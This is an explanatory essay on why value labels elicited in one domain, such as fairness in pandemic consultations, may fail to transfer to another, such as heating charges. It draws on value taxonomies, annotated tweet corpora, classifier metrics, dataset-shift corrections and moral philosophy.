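# When values elicited in one domain fail to transfer to another

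## Values, value labels and domains

Governments, companies and researchers find out what people value by running surveys, holding consultations or reading what people have written. They usually end up with a short list of named values, and whoever has the list soon wants to use it for decisions other than the one that prompted it.

A hypothetical municipality asks its residents in 2020 which pandemic restrictions to lift first. Many answer that the rules should be the same for everyone, so officials record "fairness" as a leading local value. Two years later, the municipality has to pay for a heat network, and the officials rely on that record to propose the same charge for every household. Residents call the plan unfair because a tenant in a small, draughty flat would pay as much as the owner of a villa with solar panels. The officials recorded the value correctly, and residents still hold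 the same views about the pandemic, but they don't think fairness requires equal charges for heating.

The town is hypothetical, but its first consultation has a real counterpart. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) describes how 30,000 Dutch citizens advised their government on eight options for relaxing the lockdown between 20 May and 20 July 2020. They used Participatory Value Evaluation, an online method that shows citizens the options, the impacts of each and the limits the government faces, then asks them to recommend a selection. Participants disliked options that would relax the lockdown only for specific groups, because they wanted decisions to bring "unity" and not "division". The paper reported that wish in the participants' own terms, but an official who had to file it under one of a dozen standard headings might well have chosen fairness.

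Such a heading is a value label, the name under which somebody records a value, whatever people meant by it at the time. Transfer means using labels from one domain, or subject of discussion, in another. AI developers do this when they build a system around values that people expressed elsewhere. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), guidelines for AI too often state values in non-specific language, which leaves developers to interpret them for the problem at hand.

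### What a value is

Most psychologists define values as abstract goals that motivate people and transcend situations, a definition given in *Psychology and Value*. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) describes values as beliefs tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people, and each person ranks them by importance. The trade-off among values guides action. For example, going to church may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and stimulation. Values also apply across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends.

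This reach separates values from attitudes and norms, which usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations (Schwartz, 2022). Approving of reopening hairdressers is an attitude towards one measure, and the expectation that shoppers keep their distance is a norm. Values and norms can be connected, since societies and smaller groups turn their values into guidelines about what people ought to do (*Values*, 2015).

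A preference is a ranking of options. In a study by Mouter and colleagues, participants gave the same weight to preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as to preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. A health ministry can use that ratio directly, but it does not help with decisions about a heat network or show which value produced the preference. Inferring a value from a preference can go badly wrong. In an example from Schwartz, a survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's most important goal is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but might instead belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

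Survey researchers nevertheless tend to infer values from questions about particular issues, which Schwartz objects to. One well-known set of four questions sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. Schwartz cites a 1999 study by Clarke and colleagues in which replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people fell into each group. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. The change in wording presumably did not alter respondents' deep convictions. Schwartz concludes that a measure of basic values must avoid items tied to a particular context.

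### Two lists of values

A value taxonomy is a fixed list of labels with definitions. Moral Foundations Theory and, to a lesser extent, Schwartz's theory dominate research on detecting values in text. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 49 built on Moral Foundations Theory and six on Schwartz's theory. They also found that 61 of the papers did not define the moral terms they used.

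Schwartz derived ten basic values, each with a central goal, from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups.

| Basic value | Central goal |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
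| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is in frequent contact with |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations |
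| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |

In the theory's main questionnaire, respondents rate 56 more specific values as guiding principles in their lives, and the researcher groups the answers under the ten headings. Social justice and equality count towards universalism, and national security and social order count towards security. Schwartz elsewhere names fairness as an example of a value, but it is neither one of the ten nor among the specific values he lists under them. Officials using this taxonomy would probably have recorded their residents' remarks as universalism, a label that also covers unity with nature and a world of beauty. Schwartz holds that the ten apply across virtually all situations, which would make them good candidates for transfer, but other researchers dispute this.

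Moral Foundations Theory covers less ground, since it deals only with morality and has no place for pleasure or ambition. Psychologists developed it to explain why moral themes recur across cultures that otherwise disagree. It is a description of how people judge, and carries no verdict on whether they judge well. The original version has five foundations, and each pairs a virtue with a vice:

- care and harm
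- fairness and cheating
- loyalty and betrayal, which concern one's own group
- authority and subversion, which concern rank, law and tradition
- purity and degradation, which concern keeping the body or sacred things from contamination

Very different things can trigger the same moral foundation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a table that lists marital fidelity and broken vending machines as the present-day triggers for the fairness/cheating foundation.

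Even the theory's founders have had trouble with fairness. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to argue that the label had been covering two separate concerns, equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the societies from which psychologists have drawn most of their samples.) Equality means equal treatment and equal shares. Proportionality means that people get rewards and penalties in line with what they contribute or deserve. A person can care about both, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. If one resident wanted every household to pay the same for heat and a neighbour wanted each to pay according to use, officials could record "fairness" for both, and the label would be ambiguous even before anyone applied it to a new subject.

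Some researchers prefer context-specific values to general lists. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, define a context-specific value as one applicable and defined within a particular context. They suggest that, on green energy, people could choose more easily between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that policymakers would learn more from the answer. They record each value as a name, a set of keywords and a defining goal. The keywords and goal specify what the name means, and that detail is lost when only the name is passed on. In their list for the pandemic, for example, "mental health" has the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress.

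### How a text gets its label

Residents seldom name a value from either taxonomy when they explain themselves in a consultation, so someone has to decide which labels apply to their words. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) is the best-documented example of this work. It contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech and offensive language, Hurricane Sandy, and #MeToo. All seven come from American public life, and none concerns housing or energy. Because moral language is rare on Twitter, the researchers selected tweets instead of sampling at random. For each topic, they used an automatic measure to pick the 500 tweets that looked most relevant to each of the ten virtues and vices, then added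 500 that looked neutral.

Thirteen undergraduate research assistants labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions, and at least three people read each tweet. They marked each virtue and vice separately, because a tweet can complain about harm without expressing care. If a tweet expressed no virtue or vice, they marked it as nonmoral. This gave eleven possible labels, and a tweet could have several. For example, a tweet asking whether sexism or racism is the worse oppression was labelled as both harm and cheating.

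The researchers then took a majority vote, keeping a label if at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen it, so two out of four were enough. In the election tweets, even-numbered groups of annotators produced 2,979 moral labels that met this threshold, and about 61 per cent of those had been chosen by exactly half of the annotators.

Even careful annotators often disagreed, because the value a message expresses can depend on who wrote it. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a message that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". From a secular liberal, it is probably a complaint about women's rights, which belongs under fairness and cheating. From a conservative Christian, it is more likely about purity and degradation. The annotators could not see who was writing, and their instructions told them to rely on what the text made explicit. The researchers measured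 agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For fairness, it ranged from 0.53 in the Black Lives Matter tweets to 0.03 in the hate-speech tweets. Kappa can be very low for rare labels, and hardly any of the hate-speech tweets were about fairness. With a correction for rarity, agreement on fairness ranged from 0.67 to 0.94, but this version also counts agreement that fairness is absent, which is much easier to reach than agreement that it is present.

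The nonmoral label also covers tweets on which no label wins a majority, as *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) explains. If one of three annotators sees care, another authority and the third loyalty, the tweet gets the same label as one announcing a police press briefing. The label, which more than two thirds of the Baltimore tweets carry, therefore mixes texts in which nobody found a value with texts in which each annotator found a different one.

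### Value classifiers and their scores

People cannot read every comment in a consultation with 30,000 participants, so researchers train a value classifier, a model that predicts which value labels apply to a text. Liscio and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, on the labelled tweets. The usual score for such a classifier is F1.

Suppose annotators have read 200 comments and put the label fairness on 20 of them. The classifier puts it on 25, and 15 of those are among the annotators' 20. Precision is the share of the classifier's fairness labels that the annotators confirm, here 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the annotators' fairness comments that the classifier finds, here 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

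F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would overstate how well the classifier performs. It was right on 185 of 200 comments, but a program that never assigned the label would be right on 180 and would have an F1 of 0.

When there are several labels, their F1 scores can be averaged in more than one way. If the example also included purity, and the classifier missed both comments that the annotators gave that label, its F1 for purity would be 0. Macro F1, which counts every label equally, would be 0.33. Micro F1, as Liscio and colleagues define it, weights each label by the number of texts that carry it, here 20 and 2, and would be 0.61. The gap can be larger on the Twitter corpus, where a program that labeled every tweet nonmoral would average a micro F1 of 0.46 and a macro F1 of about 0.06 across the seven topics.

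F1 measures how well a classifier reproduces the annotators' majority vote. Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that moral labels have no objective criterion and that consensus among annotators is the nearest substitute. When annotators split two to two, a classifier is scored as wrong if it agrees with the pair whose label was not used.

### Domains, cultures, languages and dates

A domain is a subject on which people speak or decide, such as pandemic policy, home heating or rent. Much of the research on whether values transfer concerns differences between populations rather than domains. Atari and colleagues, for example, note that Iranians' raw scores on the older moral foundations questionnaire cannot be compared directly with Americans', because the two populations respond to the items in different patterns. They also warn that researchers have long treated countries and cultures as the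 same thing. Language is another separate factor, and researchers have neglected it. Vida and colleagues found that only four of 92 papers dealt with more than one language. Time can also affect the comparison. If a town consults its residents on one subject in 2020 and another in 2022, some will have lost a job or moved house in between.

The cleanest comparison between domains would keep the people, the language and the approximate time the same and change only the topic. Existing data seldom allow this. The Twitter corpus is all in English, but the speakers differ between topics. Hoover and colleagues collected the Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets by hashtag, and chose the two movements partly because one leans left and the other right. For the election, they took tweets from followers of the two candidates and three newspapers. If "fairness" looks different in two of these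 collections, the cause may be the topic or the politics of the people who wrote about it.

The hypothetical municipality avoids most of that difficulty because it asks the same residents both times. However, it has no way to tell whether its list of values still applies. The word "fairness" will very likely appear in both consultations, but the shared word isn't enough to show that it does. What has to stay the same between the two consultations for the residents' answers about lockdown to guide what they pay for heat?

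## What can change when a value label moves to a new domain

Answers about lockdown can guide a decision about heating only if residents mean the same thing by "fairness" in both consultations and rank it about as highly against their other values. Officials also need to know what fairness requires given the different facts about heating. Residents may also use other words for fairness or mention it less often, but neither change would make the old answers wrong. All of these changes can look similar in residents' comments, so they are easy to confuse.

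### Five changes in "safety"

Liscio and colleagues use safety to illustrate how the expression of a value depends on the domain. In driving, safety concerns speed limits and seat belts, and in the pandemic it concerns social distancing and face masks. A plain definition such as "protection from physical harm" covers both lists, since a seat belt protects people in a crash and a mask protects them from a virus. This is an *application difference*, where one definition picks out different acts in two domains because the facts differ, in this case the dangers people face.

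In a *meaning shift*, people use one label with different definitions, so they would classify the same case differently even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose nobody has been harmed in twenty years in the underground car park beneath a block of flats, but the lighting is poor and many residents are frightened to walk through it at night. The residents call the car park safe in a consultation on road safety but unsafe in a consultation on housing, although the facts are the same. They use "safe" to mean a low chance of injury in the first consultation and freedom from fear in the second. Philosophers dispute how far two uses must differ before they count as two values, but the residents' two uses differ whichever side is right.

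A *wording shift* changes the language but not the definition. Drivers might call a junction "safe" and people discussing the pandemic might call a shop "low-risk", both meaning that few people come to harm there. Wording shifts usually accompany application differences, since talking about masks takes different nouns from talking about seat belts, but the two need different repairs. A list of synonyms is enough to deal with "low-risk", but somebody who knows only about car crashes can't learn from it why a mask would make anyone safer.

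In a *frequency shift*, people express a value more often in one domain than in another. Comments on reopening schools presumably mention safety more often than comments on loft insulation do. In a *priority shift*, people rank a value differently in different domains. For example, a resident might rank safety above freedom of movement during a lockdown but below it when the council proposes a lower speed limit, even though "safety" means protection from harm in both cases. Frequency is a poor guide to priority because people may say little about a value they rank highly if nobody disputes it.

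Real cases from professional ethics are harder to sort. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) draws on 24 professional and regulatory documents to compare what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would cause the patient serious harm. A lawyer owes honesty first to the court, and has no equivalent duty to volunteer uncomfortable truths to a client. The contrast could be an application difference, if honesty means not misleading the people who are entitled to rely on you. But the medical exception could also rank preventing harm above honesty, while still treating withholding the truth as less than honest. The guidance specifies what a doctor may do, which fits either reading.

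Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi then gave 12 language models scenarios based on these documents. The models recommended the professionally appropriate action 95.9 per cent of the time, but only 46.1 per cent of their responses appealed to the relevant professional framework, and 42.1 per cent relied on a general principle instead. Agreement about what to do is therefore weak evidence of a shared definition. Some models also changed their behaviour when no relevant fact had changed. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5 per cent in low-stakes scenarios and 30.0 per cent in high-stakes ones, although neither version was serious enough to meet the documented exception to confidentiality. This drop is not an application difference, which requires a difference in the facts that matter to the value.

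### The changes as probabilities

Machine-learning researchers have their own names for differences between the data on which they train a model and the data on which they later use it. Let *x* be a text, and let *y* be 1 if a label such as safety applies to it and 0 if not. Then p(x) describes which texts people write, p(y) how common the label is, and p(y|x) how likely the label is for a given text. A fourth quantity, p(x|y), describes which texts people write when they do or do not express the value. They are connected by

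p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish three main types of shift by what changes and what stays constant:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays constant.
- In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays constant. (They call this prior probability shift, and list several other names for it.)
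- In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, and so does p(x|y).

A pure wording shift is a covariate shift, meaning that the texts change but readers who know both vocabularies would label each text as before. A classifier can still do badly because its training texts contained little of the new vocabulary. It will then tend to miss the value more often than it detects it where it is absent. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports this pattern in a model trained on Reddit posts. On tweets, the model kept a precision of 0.44 for authority, but its recall dropped to 0.21. Unfamiliar wording would explain this, but so would annotators taking a broader view of authority on Twitter.

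A frequency shift corresponds to label shift, as long as people who express the value still write the same kinds of text. A meaning shift corresponds to concept shift, in which, according to González and colleagues, the boundaries between classes move. One of their examples is a change in the threshold for counting something as positive. If people used to call a road safe after five years without accidents but now require ten, some descriptions of roads lose the label even though the roads haven't changed.

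How an application difference fits into this scheme depends on whether the text states the relevant facts. A move from seat belts to masks changes only p(x) if the comment includes those facts, for example by saying that masks protect people from infection. If the comment leaves them out, p(y|x) can change as well.

The type of shift determines the remedy. According to *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), existing work deals mostly with covariate shift and label shift. González and colleagues knew of no method designed to estimate how common a class is under concept shift, and thought that any attempt would need a further round of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. A researcher who sees p(y|x) change might therefore pay for new annotation. That could waste money, because p(y|x) can change without any change in meaning, either because the value has become rarer or because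 the texts omit something that readers know.

### When only the frequency changes

González and colleagues remark that p(y|x) seems, at first glance, as if it should stay constant under label shift, since nothing has changed in what it means to belong to a class. It changes all the same, as real counts from the Twitter corpus show. Liscio and colleagues report that 992 of 4,891 tweets about Hurricane Sandy carry the label care, against 171 of 5,593 tweets about the Baltimore protests. That is 20.3 per cent and 3.1 per cent. (These are shares of the corpus, which is not a random sample of Twitter.)

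Suppose a classifier trained on the hurricane tweets gives a tweet a score of 0.60 for care, and that such scores are accurate there, so that 60 in 100 tweets with this score really carry the label. If a Baltimore tweet gets the same score, how likely is it to express care? Bayes' theorem splits the odds into two parts:

p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)] × [p(y=1) / p(y=0)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the text itself points to care. The second contains the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone has read the text. If p(x|y) is the same in both domains, the first bracket does not change, and the correction involves only the prior odds:

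target odds = source odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds)

1. The source odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
2. The prior odds of care are 992 / 3,899 ≈ 0.254 in the hurricane tweets and 171 / 5,422 ≈ 0.0315 in the Baltimore tweets.
3. The ratio of the prior odds is 0.0315 / 0.254 ≈ 0.124.
4. The target odds are 1.5 × 0.124 ≈ 0.186.
5. The target probability is 0.186 / 1.186 ≈ 0.16.

The tweet is more likely than not to express care if it comes from the hurricane domain, but unlikely to if it comes from the Baltimore domain, even though care means the same thing in both. A Baltimore tweet would need a hurricane score of about 0.89 to have an even chance of expressing care.

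*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the general formula for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new share of the data to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the new shares are unknown, their procedure estimates them from the unlabelled data, corrects the probabilities, uses the corrected probabilities to improve the estimate, and repeats. They tested it with a network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10 per cent of the new data, the network classified 90.1 per cent of cases correctly without correction, 93.6 per cent with the procedure and 94.0 per cent when they supplied the true shares. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) still uses this kind of reweighting.

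The correction does not fix a score that was already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that an error in the log odds is the same size before and after the correction. If the hurricane score should have been 0.50, the Baltimore figure would be 0.11 instead of 0.16.

Skipping the correction distorts totals more than the labels of single texts. González and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and then changed the share of positive reviews in the test data. When that share differed from the training share by 50 percentage points, estimates made by counting the classifier's labels were off by about 17 points on average, while estimates from the procedure by Saerens and colleagues were off by less than 3. A municipality that counts labels without the correction could badly misjudge how many residents raised a value.

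All this assumes that p(x|y) is constant, meaning that people who express care write the same kinds of tweet about a hurricane as about a protest against the police. That is doubtful, since the hurricane tweets are probably about shelter and rescue. González and colleagues note that this condition is hard to meet or verify in practice. Researchers also need to measure wording and label frequency separately, because a large difference in one does not imply a large difference in the other. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, compared the seven topics of the Twitter corpus in pairs and found a Spearman correlation of 0.165 between differences in language and differences in label frequency (p = 0.488). The paper calls this correlation strong, but it is weak and not statistically significant.

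The figure of 0.16 is still a useful baseline because a change in frequency alone would produce it. If annotators put the label on 40 per cent of the Baltimore tweets with a hurricane score of 0.60, something other than frequency must also have changed.

### When the text leaves out what readers know

In a consultation on reopening schools, most readers would label the comment "Keep the windows open" as safety, because they know that a virus can build up in stale air. In a consultation on home heating, they would more likely take it as a remark about damp or smells. The text *x* is the same but the label *y* differs, so p(y|x) has changed. If the writer had added "because of the virus", readers in both consultations would presumably have chosen safety.

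Let *u* stand for the fact missing from the text, here the writer's reason for opening a window. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) × p(u|x)

where the sum runs over the possible reasons. Suppose that readers in both consultations would apply the label safety 95 per cent of the time if they knew the reason was infection, and 5 per cent of the time if they knew it was comfort. If infection is the reason for 90 per cent of the people who write this sentence about schools, p(y|x) is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If it is the reason for only 10 per cent of those who write it about heating, p(y|x) is 0.14. The drop is huge, yet readers applied the same definition throughout.

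Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, produced the same effect with census data. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. The model was right about 70 per cent of people in West Virginia but only 61 per cent in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. "Employed" meant the same thing in both states, but two people with identical records could have different chances of being employed depending on where they lived. When the model was retrained on West Virginia data that included education, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 per cent.

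Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that if an unobserved factor influences both *x* and *y*, a change in how common that factor is can cause covariate, label and concept shift at once. The relationship between *x* and *y* stays the same for each value of the factor, but this is not visible in the observed data.

Liscio and colleagues write that the word "taxes" may go with authority on a libertarian blog and with community on a socialist one. Here, p(y|x) depends heavily on where the word appears. But libertarians and socialists could agree completely on what authority is and still disagree about whether taxation is mainly an exercise of it, so the change in p(y|x) doesn't show that they define authority differently.

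A meaning shift is a change in p(y|x, u), where *u* includes every fact that bears on whether the label applies. Nobody can list all of those facts, but a researcher can add the ones that readers in each domain would take for granted and check whether the difference between domains shrinks, as it did when Cai and colleagues added education. A difference that remains is better evidence of a meaning shift, and statistical tests can help rule out chance.

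The opposite error is also possible, since the meaning can shift while p(y|x) stays constant in the data. If nobody in either consultation mentions anything like the frightening car park, the two definitions of safety may yield the same labels. A shift can also be missed because of who assigns the labels. In the Twitter corpus, annotators applied one set of definitions to all seven topics, so *y* records what the annotators mean by care. If people caught in a hurricane and people protesting in Baltimore meant different things by it, the labels might not show this.

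### Why rankings need other data

These probabilities cannot represent priority shift, because *y* records only whether a text expresses a value. A comment that weighs safety against freedom gets both labels, regardless of which the writer thinks is more important. Detecting a change in ranking requires ratings, or choices in which people must trade some of one value for more of another.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) separates a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes only over years, from the priorities active in a particular judgment, which depend more on context. It cites a review of 25 experiments in which researchers shifted people's reported priorities, with small to medium effects. Language models' priorities can also depend on the setting. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) scored ten models on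 Schwartz's ten values, first with abstract questionnaire items and then in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models tended to give less priority to abstract, system-oriented values and more to personal and relational ones. Because this comparison changed the format of the question, it doesn't show what a change of topic would do.

In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), researchers asked language models to rate the importance of several values for AI systems in four contexts of use. Averaged over the contexts, more than half of the ratings for each of performance, privacy and accountability were "extremely important". For streaming services, only performance passed that mark. The lower ratings for privacy would reflect a shift in priorities only if "privacy" meant the same thing in every context. A model might rate privacy lower for streaming because it associates the word with viewing histories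 there and with more sensitive records elsewhere.

### Two hard cases

In the hypothetical municipality, residents wanted the same lockdown rules for everyone in 2020 but objected to the same heating charge for everyone in 2022. Perhaps fairness meant treating people alike when their circumstances are alike in both years. Residents may have seen the virus as a threat to all households, while a flat and a villa need different amounts of heat. That would be an application difference. Or perhaps fairness meant identical treatment in 2020 and payment according to use in 2022, which would be a meaning shift. We can't tell which from the 2020 answers if nobody asked about people in plainly different circumstances.

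Officials could now ask residents about such a case, for example a hypothetical lockdown rule that closed every business for six weeks, although some could keep trading online and others lost all their income. Residents who call this rule unfair have probably been using one definition all along. Those who call it fair but still object to equal heating charges are using two definitions, unless they can point to a relevant difference between the cases.

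Asking people more questions may not give a single answer about whether they consider something safe. Suppose a bus journey carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash and, during a pandemic, a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal infection. Residents accept both figures, but they call the journey safe in a consultation on transport and unsafe in a consultation on the pandemic. This is a meaning shift, because they apply the word "safe" differently to the same journey without disagreeing about the facts.

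But suppose residents use "safe" to mean "no more dangerous than is worth it" in both consultations, and rank protection from harm higher relative to getting about when the consultation is about the pandemic. Their priorities have then shifted. The earlier description also fits, because the everyday threshold for calling something safe already contains a trade-off. Officials could distinguish the two parts by asking residents how dangerous the journey is and, separately, whether that danger is acceptable. If only the second answer changes, the ranking explains the disagreement. Transferring the label "safe" alone would still cause a problem, because it would apply to the bus in one domain but not in the other.

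The five changes can be compared by their typical signs and by the harm each does when it goes unnoticed:

| Change | What it looks like in data | Harm if missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording shift | The vocabulary is new. A classifier misses many texts, but informed readers label them as before. | Officials conclude that people do not care about a value they expressed in other words. |
| Frequency shift | The share of texts with the label changes. Uncorrected scores are systematically too high or too low. | Totals are wrong, and researchers may mistake a rarer value for a redefined one. |
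| Application difference | The label goes with different acts. Disagreement shrinks when the texts state the relevant facts. | A system insists on measures from the old domain that protect nobody in the new one. |
| Meaning shift | People classify the same case differently even with the facts agreed. | Officials follow a definition that residents do not use for this subject, and believe they have residents' support. |
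| Priority shift | Ratings or trade-offs change, while people classify cases as before. | A system recognises every value correctly and still sacrifices the wrong one. |

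## Whether one label names one value across situations

Officials who reuse a lockdown record to plan a heat network have an argument on their side, though they seldom spell it out:

1. Values are goals that hold across situations.
2. A goal of that kind can be measured in one situation and applied in another.
3. So values elicited in one domain transfer to others.

Most psychologists of value accept something like the first premise, but it can be read in several ways. It could mean that a value is relevant in many situations, that it is equally important in all of them, or that it requires the same thing in all of them. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Understanding values* that values transcend specific actions and situations, but this commits him only to the weakest reading, that they are relevant in many situations. He adds that a value influences action when the context makes it relevant,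 and that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

It also matters whether the values are personal or social. *COVID-19 and Changing Values* (van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro, 2022) distinguishes personal values, which belong to someone's personality, from social values, which people share and use to justify their behaviour to others. It treats moral values, meaning what is in fact morally good, as a third sense of the word. Schwartz's theory is about personal values. Residents who explain to their council why a rule should apply to everyone are justifying themselves in public, so their comments are probably closer to social values. Someone with no generous impulses may still argue from generosity because the neighbours expect it. According to van de Poel and colleagues, people usually have some room to reinterpret social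 values and what they imply for particular actions. The values in a consultation may therefore change even if residents' personalities are stable.

### Do people keep their priorities when they change roles?

In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) tested whether values keep their importance from one part of life to another. Adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany rated 12 items, such as "polite" and "creative", three times: as family members, as students, and as Israelis or Germans. Three items measured each of four values: self-direction, achievement, conformity and benevolence. Using answers from 2,008 adolescents, the researchers correlated each value's importance in one context with its importance in another.

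The correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.21 to 0.60, with averages of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. A teenager who cares more about politeness at home than other teenagers do will probably also care more about it at school. The correlations compare people with one another, so they could stay high even if every teenager cared much less about politeness at school than at home.

Adolescents do not answer with perfect consistency even when the context stays the same. In a pilot study, 48 of them completed the questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and the correlation was 0.49. Daniel and colleagues still conclude that context makes a real difference, because participants in the main study rated all the contexts in one sitting and could remember their earlier answers, which should have raised the correlations between contexts. But the German average is higher than the retest figure,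 and the three-item scales are noisy. Their average reliability was 0.65, so two such scales would correlate at only about 0.65 even if the underlying priorities were identical. Dividing by 0.65 to correct for this gives averages of roughly 0.65 in Israel and 0.80 in Germany, which suggests that priorities carry over fairly well between these roles.

In a second study, 2,016 adolescents from minority groups also rated their values as members of their ethnic group. Among Arab adolescents and immigrants from the former Soviet Union in Israel, these ratings correlated positively with those for family, school and country. Immigrants to Germany from Turkey and the former Soviet Union were the exception. Their ratings of self-direction and conformity as members of their ethnic group correlated negatively with their ratings of the same values in the other three contexts (−0.23 to −0.41). For example,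 those who cared most about conformity as members of their ethnic group tended to care less about it as students.

Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents see conforming to their ethnic culture as an act of independence from everyone else. If so, "conformity" was an incomplete label, because it left out whose expectations a person conforms to. If two groups expected opposite things, the same definition of conformity could require opposite behavior, and this difference in application would look like a change in importance. The study can't confirm this, because it measured how important obedience was to the adolescents, not what they thought it involved. Other evidence also suggests that consistency depends on who is asked. *Value differentiation in adolescence* (2012), which covers 3,497 adolescents in the same two countries, reports larger differences between contexts among immigrants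 than among the majority, and among 16-year-olds than among 11-year-olds.

### From a value to a heating charge

Even if people's priorities were perfectly stable, officials could not learn from them alone what fairness requires of a heating charge. They would also need the second premise, and Schwartz's own advice on measurement counts against it. Schwartz writes that inferring basic values from opinions on particular issues would require asking a large number of questions across many domains, then looking for consistencies that may not be there, whereas a consultation on lockdown covers only one domain.

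W. B. Gallie also raised an older philosophical difficulty in 1956. He called some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them properly will go on disputing what their proper use is. He imagined a championship without points, in which the title goes to whichever team plays best and each team's supporters value a different quality of play. The supporters all understand the word "champions"; they are arguing about the same title, and they all accept an earlier team's play as the model.

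John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between the concept of justice and conceptions of it. People share the concept if they agree that institutions should draw no arbitrary distinctions between people when assigning basic rights and duties, and should strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Nearly every resident of the hypothetical municipality could accept Rawls's formula for both lockdown and heating and still disagree about whether the size of a flat is an arbitrary basis for a charge. Moving from one conception to another is a meaning shift even if people keep the concept, because they would then classify the same charge differently.

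In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposes a hierarchy in which designers translate a value into norms and the norms into design requirements. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that the hens should have enough living space, and the matching requirement is a minimum floor area per hen. Neither step follows logically from the one before, so someone has to judge that space is part of a hen's welfare, and then how much space is enough.

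The municipality's two decisions would share only the value at the top of such a hierarchy, fairness. Under lockdown, fairness might lead to the norm that nobody gets an exemption, and then to a single reopening date for all shops. For heating, it might lead to the norm that nobody should pay more because of a landlord's bad insulation, and then to a cap on what tenants pay per square metre. The second norm depends on who owns the buildings and who can insulate them, and residents had no reason to mention either when they talked about shops.

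### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons suggests that officials could not safely transfer even something more concrete than fairness, such as "treat every household identically". In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Dancy finds the same pattern in reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

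"Borrowed" and "looks red" mean the same throughout Dancy's examples. When a label's meaning shifts, people apply it to different cases, whereas in these examples they apply it to the same cases but it counts in a different direction. Residents might agree that a single lockdown rule and a single heating charge both treat everyone identically, but count this in favour of the rule and against the charge.

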